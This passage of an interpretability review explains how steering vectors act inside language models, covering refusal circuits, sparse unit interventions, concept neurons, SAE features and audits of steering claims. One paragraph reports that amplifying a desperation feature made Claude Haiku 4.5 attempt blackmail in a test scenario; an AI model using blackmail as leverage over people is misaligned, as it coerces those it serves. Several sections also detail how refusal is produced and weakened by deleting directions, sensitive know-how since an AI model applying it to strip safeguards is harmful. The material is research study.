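Most of the studies so far started from neurons or coordinates and tested which behaviours depend on them. Steering research tends to start from a direction that already changes a behaviour, which leaves open how the rest of the model turns that direction into different words. A case study from April 2026 traced this process for refusal, which developers train into chat models so that they decline harmful requests. It found that steering vectors from three methods act through largely the same connections, and that their effects depend very little on changing which tokens the model's attention heads attend to.

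### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split the work of an attention head into two separable operations. The *QK circuit* (for query and key) decides where the head looks. It scores each available token against the current one, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The *OV circuit* (for output and value) determines what the head copies from the tokens it looks at. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head adds

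$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the stream at position $i$, where $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix.

Now suppose that researchers add $\alpha v$ to the stream at every position, as the case study did. If we ignore normalisation and hold the attention weights fixed, the head's output becomes

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(x_j + \alpha v) W_{OV} = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} + \alpha v W_{OV}$$

because the weights add up to 1. The head finds $v$ wherever it looks, so it always writes the same extra vector. The case study calls $vW_{OV}$ the head's *steering value vector*.

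There is also a mathematical reason to expect a smaller effect on the head's attention weights. The score for a pair of positions is $x_i W_{QK} x_j^\top$, and adding $\alpha v$ to both vectors creates three new terms. Two of them are the same for every $j$, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax weights. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 5 and 3. Only the third term, $\alpha v W_{QK} x_j^\top$, can change the weights. In real models the cancellation is inexact because of normalisation and position encoding.

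### Tracing a vector through a whole response

Activation patching replaces part of one run of a model with the same part of another run and measures the change in the output. Researchers often do this for a single token, but a refusal unfolds over many. The case study therefore used a multi-token version:

1. The team collected responses to harmful and harmless requests, with and without steering.
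2. They ran each finished response through the model twice, once with the vector and once without, and kept the positions where the two runs preferred different next tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, this left about 40,000 of 154,000 positions.
3. At each of these positions, they took the logit of the steered run's choice minus the logit of the unsteered run's choice. Call this difference $m$.
4. They estimated how much each connection contributes to $m$.
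5. They kept the highest-scoring connections and dropped any that didn't lie on a path from the steered layer to the output.

A connection runs from a sender (an attention head, a feed-forward block or the steered stream itself) to a receiver (a head's query, key or value input, a feed-forward block or the final output). Its score is

$$(z - z^*) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial m}{\partial r}$$

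where $z$ and $z^*$ are the sender's outputs with and without steering, and $r$ is the receiver's input. The slope comes from Integrated Gradients, with $T$ steering strengths between zero and full strength. In an invented example, steering moves $m$ from −3 to 2. A connection with a score of 1 then carries an estimated fifth of the change.

A *circuit* here is a set of these connections that preserves the effect of steering when all the others carry their unsteered values. Its parts are coarser than those in Arora and colleagues' work, because a whole feed-forward block counts as one part, however many neurons it contains. The smallest circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 used roughly a tenth of the connections (900 of 8,790 in Gemma).

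### Three methods that share a circuit

The team compared three kinds of vector in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first was the usual difference of means. The other two were trained with the model's weights frozen, one to make desired responses more probable and the other to make them more probable relative to undesired ones. In Qwen 3 8B, the team tested only the difference of means.

To compare the circuits, they took the circuit for one vector and measured its faithfulness for another. The swapped circuits kept most of their faithfulness, whereas random circuits twice as large performed poorly. The circuits are "functionally interchangeable" in this sense. This result is more useful than counting shared connections, because two circuits could share many connections and differ in the few that matter.

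The three vectors are not fully independent, though. All three act at the same layer, which the team chose because the difference of means worked best there. The team also trained the other two vectors partly on responses from a model steered with the difference of means, so they may partly reproduce its effect.

Random circuits are also a fairly weak baseline, because some connections may carry almost any large change at that layer to the output. Testing the refusal circuits on a vector for an unrelated behaviour, such as writing in French, would show how specific they are to refusal.

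### Freezing attention

To test attention weights and values separately, the team generated each token in two passes. They ran the model without the vector and saved its attention weights, then ran it with the vector but used the saved weights. They did the same for the values that heads copy. In two further tests, they subtracted the vector only from the direct input to the heads' values, or only from the direct input to the feed-forward blocks.

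The table gives the loss in percentage points, averaged over three models and two sets of requests, one harmless and one harmful. The full effect of steering was about 80 to 99 points.

| What the team blocked | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in where heads look | 8.8 | 3 to 15 |
| All changes in what heads copy | 64.0 | 47 to 96 |
| The vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 47.0 | 17 to 86 |
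| The vector's direct effect on feed-forward blocks | 45.2 | 23 to 76 |

Steering refusal thus works mostly without redirecting attention. The last two rows compare attention and the feed-forward blocks more fairly, and they are almost equal. The 64-point loss doesn't show that attention matters more, because freezing the values also removes changes that reach them through earlier blocks.

The circuits also suggest a large role for the feed-forward blocks. In Llama, the 1,000 highest-scoring connections for the difference-of-means vector end in these places:

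| Receiver | Share of all connections | Share of the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Head queries | 58.2% | 5.7% |
| Head keys | 19.4% | 1.8% |
| Head values | 19.4% | 31.9% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 2.7% | 52.8% |
| Final output | 0.3% | 7.8% |

A connection to a feed-forward block feeds thousands of neurons, so it has more chances to score highly than a connection to a single attention head. Even so, an explanation of refusal steering that covers only attention omits about half of the strongest connections.

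To get some idea of what each head contributes, the team multiplied its steering value vector by the unembedding and looked at which tokens the result promotes. Gemma's trained vector for desired responses promotes meaningless tokens such as "httphttps" when multiplied by the unembedding directly. After it passes through one head in layer 16, the top tokens include "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and the same head gives similar words for all three vectors. Other heads are harder to interpret, such as one in layer 17 whose list has "never" and "malignant" alongside "ciudad" and "jButton". The few words highlighted for each head therefore make some heads look more coherent than they are.

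### Other vectors and other routes

The small role of the QK circuit can't be a general rule about steering. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) study vectors added to a head's queries instead of to the residual stream. Such a vector $q$ changes the attention score for token $j$ by an amount proportional to $q \cdot k_j$, where $k_j$ is that token's key. It changes nothing else directly, so it can work only by redirecting attention. When the team removed the parts of the vector that aligned with the main differences between keys, steering largely stopped working.

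Vectors for other behaviours can bypass attention almost entirely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examines vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added near the end of the network acts through a feed-forward block and directly on the unembedding. Few layers remain after that point, so the difference from refusal may be due to the layer as much as the behaviour.

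In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined the feed-forward blocks in 18 pairs of base and chat-tuned models. They read the residual stream through the unembedding before and after each block to measure how far the block shifted it toward words of refusal and away from words of compliance, and compared this shift on harmful and harmless requests. Chat tuning increased the blocks' net contribution in all 18 pairs. The median share of their positive contributions that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

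Reading every layer through the final unembedding understates the role of early blocks, which can cause a refusal by supplying information that later blocks turn into words. In Weng and colleagues' interventions, changing the output of early attention blocks did change how strongly the model leaned toward refusal. Restoring later feed-forward blocks to their original outputs undid much more of that change than restoring later attention blocks. This is consistent with attention supplying information about harm and feed-forward blocks turning it into a refusal. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) also links refusal to a small set of MLP neurons, about 0.1% of the total.

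### How many coordinates a vector needs

The case study also tested each vector with some of its coordinates set to zero. The best methods for choosing these coordinates ranked them using the gradients of $m$. Vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of coordinates set to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. The table shows how often Gemma refused harmless requests when steered with the difference-of-means vector. Without steering, it refused 1% of them.

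| Coordinates removed | Lowest gradients first | Smallest entries first | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.2% | 99.5% | 100% | 97% |
| 83.7% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 12.5% |
| 94.9% | 93.5% | 52% | 12.5% |
| 97.8% | 60% | 12.5% | 2% |
| 99.2% | 19.5% | 5.5% | 4% |

Removing coordinates from a steering vector can weaken its effect on one measure much sooner than on another. A Llama vector with only 9 of its 3,072 coordinates left still changed responses to harmful requests, but it hardly ever made the model refuse harmless ones.

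These results don't show that refusal depends on only a few special coordinates. In a long vector with normally distributed random entries, the largest 16% of entries account for almost 60% of the squared length, so the vector still points in roughly the same direction after the rest are removed. The gradient method's advantage at 95% and above is better evidence that some coordinates matter more than their size suggests.

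By the same arithmetic, a random vector would need about 55% of its coordinates to hold 95% of its squared length. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports that the refusal direction needed 51% to 54% in four models, and that these coordinates carried most of its effect. Siu and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction partly lines up with the stream's axes, but figures this close to the random baseline are weak evidence of that. Their control, which randomly rotates the direction, doesn't settle the question either, because the rotated vector is no longer a refusal direction and would probably fail even with all its coordinates intact.

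In the case study, the coordinates that survived for the three vectors overlapped more than expected by chance at every threshold, by the same measure Nikankin and colleagues used for arithmetic neurons. Some of this overlap probably comes from the selection method. The gradients measure how sensitive the model is to each coordinate at that layer, and this sensitivity would be similar for any vector that pushes toward refusal.

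### A way into the circuit

Two vectors can have the same effect on a component without being similar. For example, (1, 2) and (1, −2) point in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.6), but both add 1 to the input of a neuron with input weights (1, 0). If later components respond to only part of a vector, many different vectors can start the same process. The number of vectors that produce refusals is therefore weak evidence of how many refusal directions the model itself uses.

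In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information.

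Deleting directions gave a different result. Without the direction for harmful requests, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. So adding a vector can make several kinds of refusal look like one mechanism, even though they depend on partly different components.

A steering direction may therefore affect a circuit without being part of it. Whether it is part of the circuit depends on whether the model also writes along it without steering. There is some evidence that the model does so for the difference of means. Siu and colleagues deleted this direction from the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks, and found that 28% to 48% of the blocks before the steered layer were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of deleting it from the whole stream. Those blocks must normally write something along the direction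 that later layers use. There is no comparable evidence for the two trained vectors in the case study.

The circuits need a similar test. They explain the difference between steered and unsteered runs, but a model may refuse in a different way when it isn't steered. To find out whether ordinary refusals depend on the same connections, researchers could disable those connections in an unsteered model and count how often it still refuses harmful requests.

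The case study provides evidence of a shared circuit for only one behaviour, refusal, at one layer in each model. The comparison between methods covers only two models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters. Refusal may be unusually easy to steer through a shared circuit because it often begins with one of a few stock phrases, and the model's next words tend to follow from them. Honesty, for example, has no standard opening, so vectors for it could work through circuits with much less in common.

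## Replacing a steering direction with a few neurons

The refusal case study began with steering vectors and looked for the parts of the model that carry their effects. Researchers can also adjust a few units directly, without a vector. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) did this on 12 simple tasks in three models, using a method they call DSI. Adjusting between 1 and 64 units, fewer than 0.1% of those available, was usually enough to make a model carry out a task.

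The units that Ernst and colleagues call neurons are coordinates of vectors inside attention heads, not MLP neurons. Each attention head gathers information from the text into a short vector, which has 128 or 256 coordinates in these models. A matrix then turns that vector into an update to the residual stream. DSI changes individual coordinates of the vector at the last token of the prompt. Across all heads, Qwen 3 8B has 147,456 such coordinates, Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016 and Gemma 3 4B has 69,632.

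Six of the tasks have the answer in the prompt, such as picking the fruit from "date, penguin, reindeer", while the other six don't, such as naming the capital of Ecuador or translating "loved" into French. Ten worked examples in the prompt show the model which task to do. Without them, nothing in the prompt indicates whether to translate "loved", capitalise it or repeat it. The intervention has to supply that information, but not the French word itself, because the model can already translate.

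### Choosing the units

DSI first records every unit's activation on up to 100 prompts with ten examples and up to 100 prompts with none. For each unit $j$, it subtracts the averages:

$$a'_j = \bar{a}_j^{\,\text{with}} - \bar{a}_j^{\,\text{without}}$$

This is the subtraction behind a difference-of-means vector, applied to the heads in every layer at once. The next step estimates how much the correct token's logit, $f_y$, would rise if researchers added $a'_j$ to the unit on a prompt without examples:

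$$\text{effect}_j \approx a'_j \times \text{average of } \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial a_j}$$

A unit with a difference of 2 and a slope of 0.5 has an estimated effect of 1, while a unit with a difference of 0.1 and a slope of 3 has an estimated effect of 0.3. The slopes come from a modified gradient with much the same corrections as RelP.

DSI then selects the $n$ units with the largest estimates, for a preset $n$. It sets the scaling factor $s_j$ to 1 for the selected units and 0 for the rest. The intervention adds $s_j a'_j$ to each unit.

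Finally, a search adjusts the factors to make the correct token more probable. It minimises the cross-entropy

$$\log \sum_i e^{f_i} - f_y$$

which doesn't change if every logit rises by the same amount, so the search can't succeed by raising them all. At most $n$ factors may be nonzero at any step, but a unit from outside the set can replace one inside it. The search runs for up to 50 steps, and the team repeated it from several starting points.

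### Why the units have to be chosen together

The first estimates are not very reliable. For English-to-French translation in Llama, the team sampled units from the 16 with the highest estimated effects and adjusted them one at a time. According to the estimates, every adjustment should have raised the logit of the correct French word, but some lowered it. The logit also didn't change in proportion to the size of the adjustment. When the team adjusted two units in different layers, the logit was highest when the two adjustments had different strengths. Multiplying a whole set of units by one number, as researchers do with a steering vector, can therefore miss the best combination.

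Ernst and colleagues use a small example to show how interactions arise. One unit holds a number $x$, two later units copy it, and the output is the product of the two copies. If $x$ is 3, the output is 9.

| Change | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the first unit | 4 × 4 = 16 | 7 |
| Add 1 to one of the copies | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 |
| Make both changes | 5 × 4 = 20 | 11 |

The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains. Slopes measured at the start predict a gain of 6 + 3 = 9. If researchers make the second change and then remeasure the slope for the first, the predicted gain from the first change rises from 6 to 7, which is closer to the truth. Transformers contain many products that behave this way, for example where attention weights multiply the values that a head copies.

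An earlier version of the paper tested how much the refinement and the modified gradient contribute. Averaging its results over all 12 tasks and three models gives these accuracies:

| Units adjusted | Full method | No refinement | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 79% | 44% | 44% |
| 32 | 83% | 56% | 55% |
| 64 | 86% | 66% | 63% |

Sixteen units chosen by the full method did better than 64 chosen from the first estimates alone. Ranking units by their individual effects is therefore a poor way to find a small group that works, as it was for the redundant neurons in the "an" community.

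Allowing more units doesn't always improve accuracy. On English-to-French translation in Llama, accuracy was 77% with a limit of 8 units, 80% with 16 and 64% with 32. The search could have chosen the same 16 units when the limit was 32, so it must have either missed a better solution or fitted the training prompts too closely.

### Comparison with function vectors

Ernst and colleagues took their tasks from a 2024 study by Todd and colleagues, which introduced *function vectors*. To make one, researchers average the outputs of a few influential attention heads over prompts with examples, then sum the averages. They add the result to the residual stream at one layer while the model processes a prompt without examples.

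DSI outperformed function vectors and often matched the accuracy of prompts with ten examples. This is good evidence that a few dozen units can be enough to select a task. It is weaker evidence that sparse interventions are better than dense ones, because DSI also tunes the strength of every unit to make the correct answers more probable, whereas a function vector is built from averages. A dense vector tuned on the same prompts would be a fairer comparison.

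The team also found that small sets of units did clearly better when spread over many layers than when restricted to one. In the earlier version of the experiments, the sets of 64 units involved many heads, mostly in the middle and later layers. Steering at the single best layer may therefore require a much larger intervention than making small changes in several layers.

### The same intervention as a sum of directions

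Adjusting a head's coordinate has a simple effect on the residual stream. If $z_c$ is the value of coordinate $c$, the head adds

$$\sum_c z_c\, o_c$$

to the stream, where $o_c$ is a fixed row of the head's output matrix. Adding $\delta$ to one coordinate therefore adds $\delta\, o_c$ to the stream. For instance, if $o_c$ is (0.5, 0, −0.5) and $\delta$ is 4, the stream gains (2, 0, −2). The same thing happens when an MLP neuron's activation changes, with $w_j$ in place of $o_c$.

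All the units that DSI adjusts in layer $\ell$ together add

$$v_\ell = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{layer } \ell} s_c\, a'_c\, o_c$$

This is an ordinary steering vector, added with a strength $\alpha$ of 1. A sparse intervention is therefore also a set of steering vectors, one for each layer it modifies. These vectors are dense because a typical $o_c$ is nonzero in every coordinate of the stream.

Gemma 3 is a partial exception. It normalises the output of the whole attention block before adding it to the residual stream, so the change also depends on the other heads' outputs.

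A steering vector can usually be converted into changes to head coordinates, too. In Qwen 3 8B, the heads in one layer have 32 × 128 = 4,096 coordinates in total, the same number as the residual stream. Unless the output matrix loses some directions, researchers could reproduce any steering vector at that point by adjusting all 4,096. DSI's contribution is that adjusting very few of them can be enough to steer the model.

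In general, no single vector added at one layer has the same effect as two vectors added at different layers. For example, a vector added in layer 10 affects every later layer, while a second vector added in layer 20 does not affect layers 11 to 19.

It is less clear whether the individual coordinates mean anything. Unlike MLP neurons, they don't form a privileged basis, because no nonlinearity acts on them between the matrix that produces them and the next matrix applied to them. One could therefore rotate the coordinates, adjusting both matrices to match, without changing what the model does.

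Randomly rotating each head's coordinates and running DSI again would test whether the particular coordinates matter. If equally small sets still worked, the choice of heads and layers would matter more than the coordinates. If DSI needed many more units, training must have aligned useful directions with the coordinates. This is possible because common training algorithms adjust each weight separately. Until this is tested, a successful DSI set is weaker evidence for feature-specific neurons than the rescaling of a single MLP neuron by Arora and colleagues.

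Steering can be sparse without selecting single coordinates. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) multiplies each of a few whole activation vectors by a number, which strengthens, weakens or reverses it. This was often enough to switch a prediction between a correct and an incorrect answer. Multiplying a vector $a$ by $1 + \beta$ is the same as adding $\beta a$, so this is also steering, but the direction changes with the input.

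### Units that other tasks share with copying

Small sets of units are easier to compare across tasks than dense vectors. In the earlier version of the paper, Ernst and colleagues looked for parts that different tasks might share. They suspected that changing a verb to the past tense involves copying the verb and then altering it, so they also ran DSI on a task that only required copying a word.

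In Qwen, 23 of the 32 units for the past tense were also among the 2,048 units for copying. Two random sets of those sizes would share fewer than one unit on average. The team then adjusted the two parts of the past-tense set separately:

| Units adjusted | Past-tense accuracy | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| All 32 | 85% | 65% |
| The 23 shared with copying | 3% | 92% |
| The other 9 | 37% | 27% |

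The two tests use different words, so the accuracies in a row can add up to more than 100%. The shared units made the model copy and almost never produced the past tense. The other nine produced it much more often, but neither group came close to the full set's accuracy. The gap was wider with 16 units, where the two groups scored 3% and 1% alone and 84% together. This looks like the AND gates described earlier, which require every input.

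Llama gave a similar result for translation into French. Eleven of its 16 translation units were also copying units. Adjusting those eleven gave 92% accuracy on copying and 1% on translation. Adjusting the other five gave 25% on translation, and adjusting all 16 gave 80%.

These results are consistent with some units carrying the word forward and others determining how to change it. However, the search tunes the strengths of all the units in a set together, so a subset may fail because its strengths were tuned for the full set. Splitting each set at random into groups of the same sizes would show how much of the loss comes from this joint tuning.

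The effects also differed in longer answers. Adjusting all 32 past-tense units made Qwen repeat "I started reading the book in 15 pages" over and over when asked whether Annie Ernaux's books are good. Adjusting only the nine not shared with copying produced a coherent answer, but on some other prompts it failed to put the answer in the past tense.

The shared copying units are not yet good candidates for hubs. The past-tense result comes from Qwen and the translation result from Llama, so they don't show that any one unit serves all three tasks. The tasks may also share a step, as months and plain sums do. Steering shows that pushing these units can trigger copying, but not that the model normally relies on them. To test that, researchers could give the model ten examples, return the units to the values they have without examples, and measure whether accuracy falls.

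### Steering hundreds of concepts

AxBench tests steering on several hundred concepts in open-ended writing, such as "references to candy and confectionery products". A language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is their harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 brings the whole score to 0, so a method can't do well by filling the text with the concept if the response ignores the instruction or isn't fluent.

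For this test, the team adjusted units at every token except the first and used example texts about each concept instead of prompts with worked examples. DSI performed about as well as recent steering methods, but only with larger sets of units. A few dozen units may be enough to select a well-defined task with a short answer, but changing the content of a whole response seems to take more.

Each concept has its own set of units, so the team could compare concepts by how much their sets overlap. They used the Jaccard index, as in the study of arithmetic heuristics. Two sets of 256 units that share 64 contain 448 different units in total, so they score 64/448, or about 0.14. Two random sets of 256 from Gemma 2 2B's 53,248 head coordinates would share only about one and score about 0.002.

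The team used this index to cluster the concepts, with a set of 256 units for each concept. Similar sets tended to steer related concepts. In Gemma 2 2B, one cluster contains three concepts about relationships, another contains concepts about stories and fictional worlds, and a third consists mostly of conditional phrases and expressions of necessity.

Other clusters are harder to explain. A largely legal and financial cluster in the same model includes temperature measurements. In Gemma 2 9B, one cluster of 14 concepts includes security, real estate, past-tense verbs and a concept that combines big data with hadron physics. The coherent clusters could also partly reflect similar training examples, since texts about legal rights and legal obligations use many of the same words.

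A neuron that appears in the sets for many unrelated concepts might be a hub. To test this, researchers would have to remove it from the unsteered model and measure the damage to unrelated abilities.

### What concept neurons have in common

DSI picks units by their effect on the output. An older steering method, which Suau and colleagues introduced in 2023, picks neurons by how well their activations detect a concept. *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) calls these *expert neurons* and studies whether people can make sense of them.

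The method ranks sentences by a neuron's activation and calculates the average precision of that ranking for a concept. For example, if the concept is "cat" and four sentences are ranked cat, dog, cat, dog, the precision is 1/1 at the first cat sentence and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. A neuron is an expert if its average precision exceeds a threshold. An earlier version of the work, *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (2025), used 400 sentences about each concept and 1,000 about others. A neuron that responded at random would score about 0.29, so the lowest threshold, 0.5, is fairly lenient.

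The earlier version examined three Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. For 1,000 pairs of words, it compared the overlap between the two words' sets of experts with people's ratings of how similar the words are. In the largest model the correlation was 0.79, close to the 0.84 between different people's ratings. Similarity between the words' final-layer vectors, or embeddings, had a correlation of at most 0.25 with people's ratings. The later version reports that expert neurons also match human ratings better than sentence embeddings and SAE features do.

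The correlation was highest at the threshold of 0.5. Much of the information about similarity therefore seems to lie in neurons that favour a concept only moderately, not just in the most specialised ones. But a stricter threshold leaves many pairs with no experts in common, especially in the small model, so the comparison between thresholds isn't entirely fair.

Neurons that were experts for related concepts were often also experts for the broader category. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 42% of the neurons that were experts for "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal", compared with 0.6% and 8% in two baselines. Across ten categories, the share ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports. A neuron that responds to every animal is involved in several concepts, but it is better described as a neuron for one broad feature than as a hub.

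These comparisons use only activations. Suau and colleagues showed that changing expert neurons can steer the text a model generates, but not every expert necessarily contributes. Some may respond to words that often accompany the concept. For example, a neuron for "pet" could be an expert for both "cat" and "dog" without representing either. Testing the experts on sentences about cats that avoid the usual vocabulary of pets would help distinguish neurons for "cat" from neurons for "pet", and ablating the experts would show whether the model uses them to write about cats.

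## Which directions change behaviour, and how to check

Like an expert neuron, a direction can detect a concept without helping the model produce it. A direction $d$ detects a concept if $x \cdot d$ is reliably larger when the text is about that concept, and produces it if adding $\alpha d$ to the stream makes the model write about it. The two can differ because detection depends on what earlier layers have written to the stream, while production depends on what later layers read from it.

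Suppose text about Paris moves a two-coordinate residual stream from (0, 0) to (3, 1), and later layers use only the second coordinate. If both coordinates are equally noisy, the first is the better detector because it moves further, but only adding to the second steers the model. The difference of means, (3, 1), can both detect and steer, although 90% of its squared length is in the first coordinate and has no effect on later layers.

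### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, score SAE features separately for detecting patterns in the input and for affecting the output. *Input features* mostly reflect the text the model is reading, and *output features* push the model toward particular words.

Both scores use the *logit lens*, which multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding, to list the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. For the input score, the team took sentences that strongly activate the feature and noted the token with the highest activation in each. The input score is the share of these tokens that are on the list.

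For the output score, they gave the model the words "In my experience," and greatly increased the feature's activity. If the highest-ranked token from the list then has rank $r$ and probability $p$, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the feature amplified minus $P$ without. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, and the score is almost the same as the rise in probability.

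The team scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those between the two groups had low scores on both.

One layer-8 feature fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a layer-22 feature that has an output score of 0.81 made the model continue "She saw a" with a girl whose hair was a mess. A few features score fairly high on both but can still behave like the "primary" feature. For example, steering with one for "contact" produced "lenses" repeatedly.

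To measure the gain from selecting by output score, the team counted how many of a feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in each short text the steered model wrote. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. Some of the gain comes from choosing late layers, where the average was already about 0.8. The test is also partly circular, because the score and the count use the same list of tokens.

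AxBench, which rates whole responses, is a more independent test. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 (86%) for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 (21%) for layer 31. The paper's headline improvement of two to three times is relative to the lower SAE scores that AxBench had reported.

Selection also drops every concept whose feature scores badly, so the higher average covers only the concepts these features can steer, and steering may not have improved for any one of them. Adding a written instruction to the prompt still scored much higher, at about 1.07.

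### What a feature connects to

Two features can promote the same words through the unembedding but affect the model differently, because much of a feature's influence passes through later features. Goel and colleagues at Anthropic found two cross-layer transcoder features that both seemed to represent green. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

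They explain the difference with a measure called TWERA, which ranks a feature's connections to later features. It starts from the *virtual weight* between two features, which is how well the direction the first one writes matches the direction the second one reads. This is the same idea as $u_k \cdot v$ in the earlier formula. TWERA then weights it by statistics on how the features activate together, since a strong connection matters little if the second feature is never active in the same texts as the first.

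The feature that changed the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A direction that has no effect on one prompt may still steer the model on another.

For a broader test, the team assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features using different kinds of information about them. In the table, a score of 0 means the right feature always ranked first and 1 means it always ranked last, so guessing would average 0.5.

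| Information given to Opus 4.7 | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that most activate the feature | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections helped more than promoted tokens did, but even the best result is closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. The sample of ten groups is also small, and the post gives no margins of error. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary and don't name the model they steered in the colour tests.

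In a separate example, only one of several desperation-related features examined in Claude Haiku 4.5 had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Adding that feature made the model attempt blackmail in a test scenario that it normally refuses to take part in. None of the other features had this effect.

### Present but not aligned with the output

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tests whether the logit lens can predict which concepts will steer and at which layer. The main measure, $A_{\text{lin}}$, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding $W_U$ to the stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

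$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \text{share of prompts on which } W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell) \text{ ranks the correct token first}$$

A second measure, $A_{\text{mlp}}$, replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + f(h_\ell)$, where $f$ is a small neural network trained to help predict the correct token. This network is a probe, separate from the model's own MLPs. If $A_{\text{mlp}}$ is high and $A_{\text{lin}}$ is low, information about the correct token seems to be present in a form that the unembedding can't use directly.

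The controlled experiments used 24 concepts, each with two possible one-token answers, such as "Europe"/"Asia" or "solid"/"liquid". Billa built a difference-of-means vector for one answer, added it to prompts that called for the other, and measured how much the first answer's probability rose. Across five models, the rank correlation between a concept's highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91.

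Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts whose highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ was above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three models, but only 0.50 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma 2 2B. Those two models had only 9 and 12 such concepts, respectively, so correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

Sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," illustrate a concept that is present but not aligned with the output. In Gemma 2 2B, the trained probe recovered the next item on about 91% of prompts at layer 5, whereas the logit lens did not recover it on any prompt before layer 18. Steering at layer 13 had no measurable effect, but steering at layer 24, where $A_{\text{lin}}$ peaked, raised the target's probability by at least 16 percentage points.

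Billa's explanation is that adding $d$ to the stream changes the logits by roughly $W_U d$, ignoring normalisation, so steering won't favour the target token unless $W_U d$ does. For the concept of even and odd numbers, $A_{\text{lin}}$ reached 0.27, but the target ranked below 13,000th among the tokens that $d$ promotes, and steering had almost no effect.

The experiments don't establish that concepts with high $A_{\text{mlp}}$ and low $A_{\text{lin}}$ are nonlinearly encoded, as Billa describes them. An ordinary linear classifier separated target prompts from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including those where steering had no effect. So the information that separated the prompts was linearly available, but not along a direction that promoted the right token. The trained probe may also have learned to work out some answers itself, for example that Thursday follows Wednesday.

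A steering vector can also work without aligning with the output, because later layers can convert it into something useful. For example, Gemma's trained refusal vector worked even though the tokens it directly promotes are meaningless. Billa's rule is better supported for one-word answers than for behaviours that span a whole response.

Differences in steering strength may also have inflated the correlation. Billa added each difference-of-means vector without rescaling it, and the vector's length was 112.5 for continents but 13.9 for even and odd numbers. Among ten concepts whose vector lengths the paper lists, the three with the shortest vectors also had the three smallest effects. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much alignment matters apart from strength.

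### Comparing steering between models

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited steering in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. A common procedure is to add an unscaled difference of means at a fixed layer and measure the probability of the target's first token. With this procedure, steering seemed to work steadily better as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

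The audit sets four requirements:

- Researchers choose the layer, strength and any other settings on one set of data and test them on another.
- They express steering strength in units that are comparable between models.
- They show that the target direction raises the target relative to a control, that the control's direction does the reverse, and that random directions do neither.
- They compare the results with a null, such as shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and report confidence intervals.

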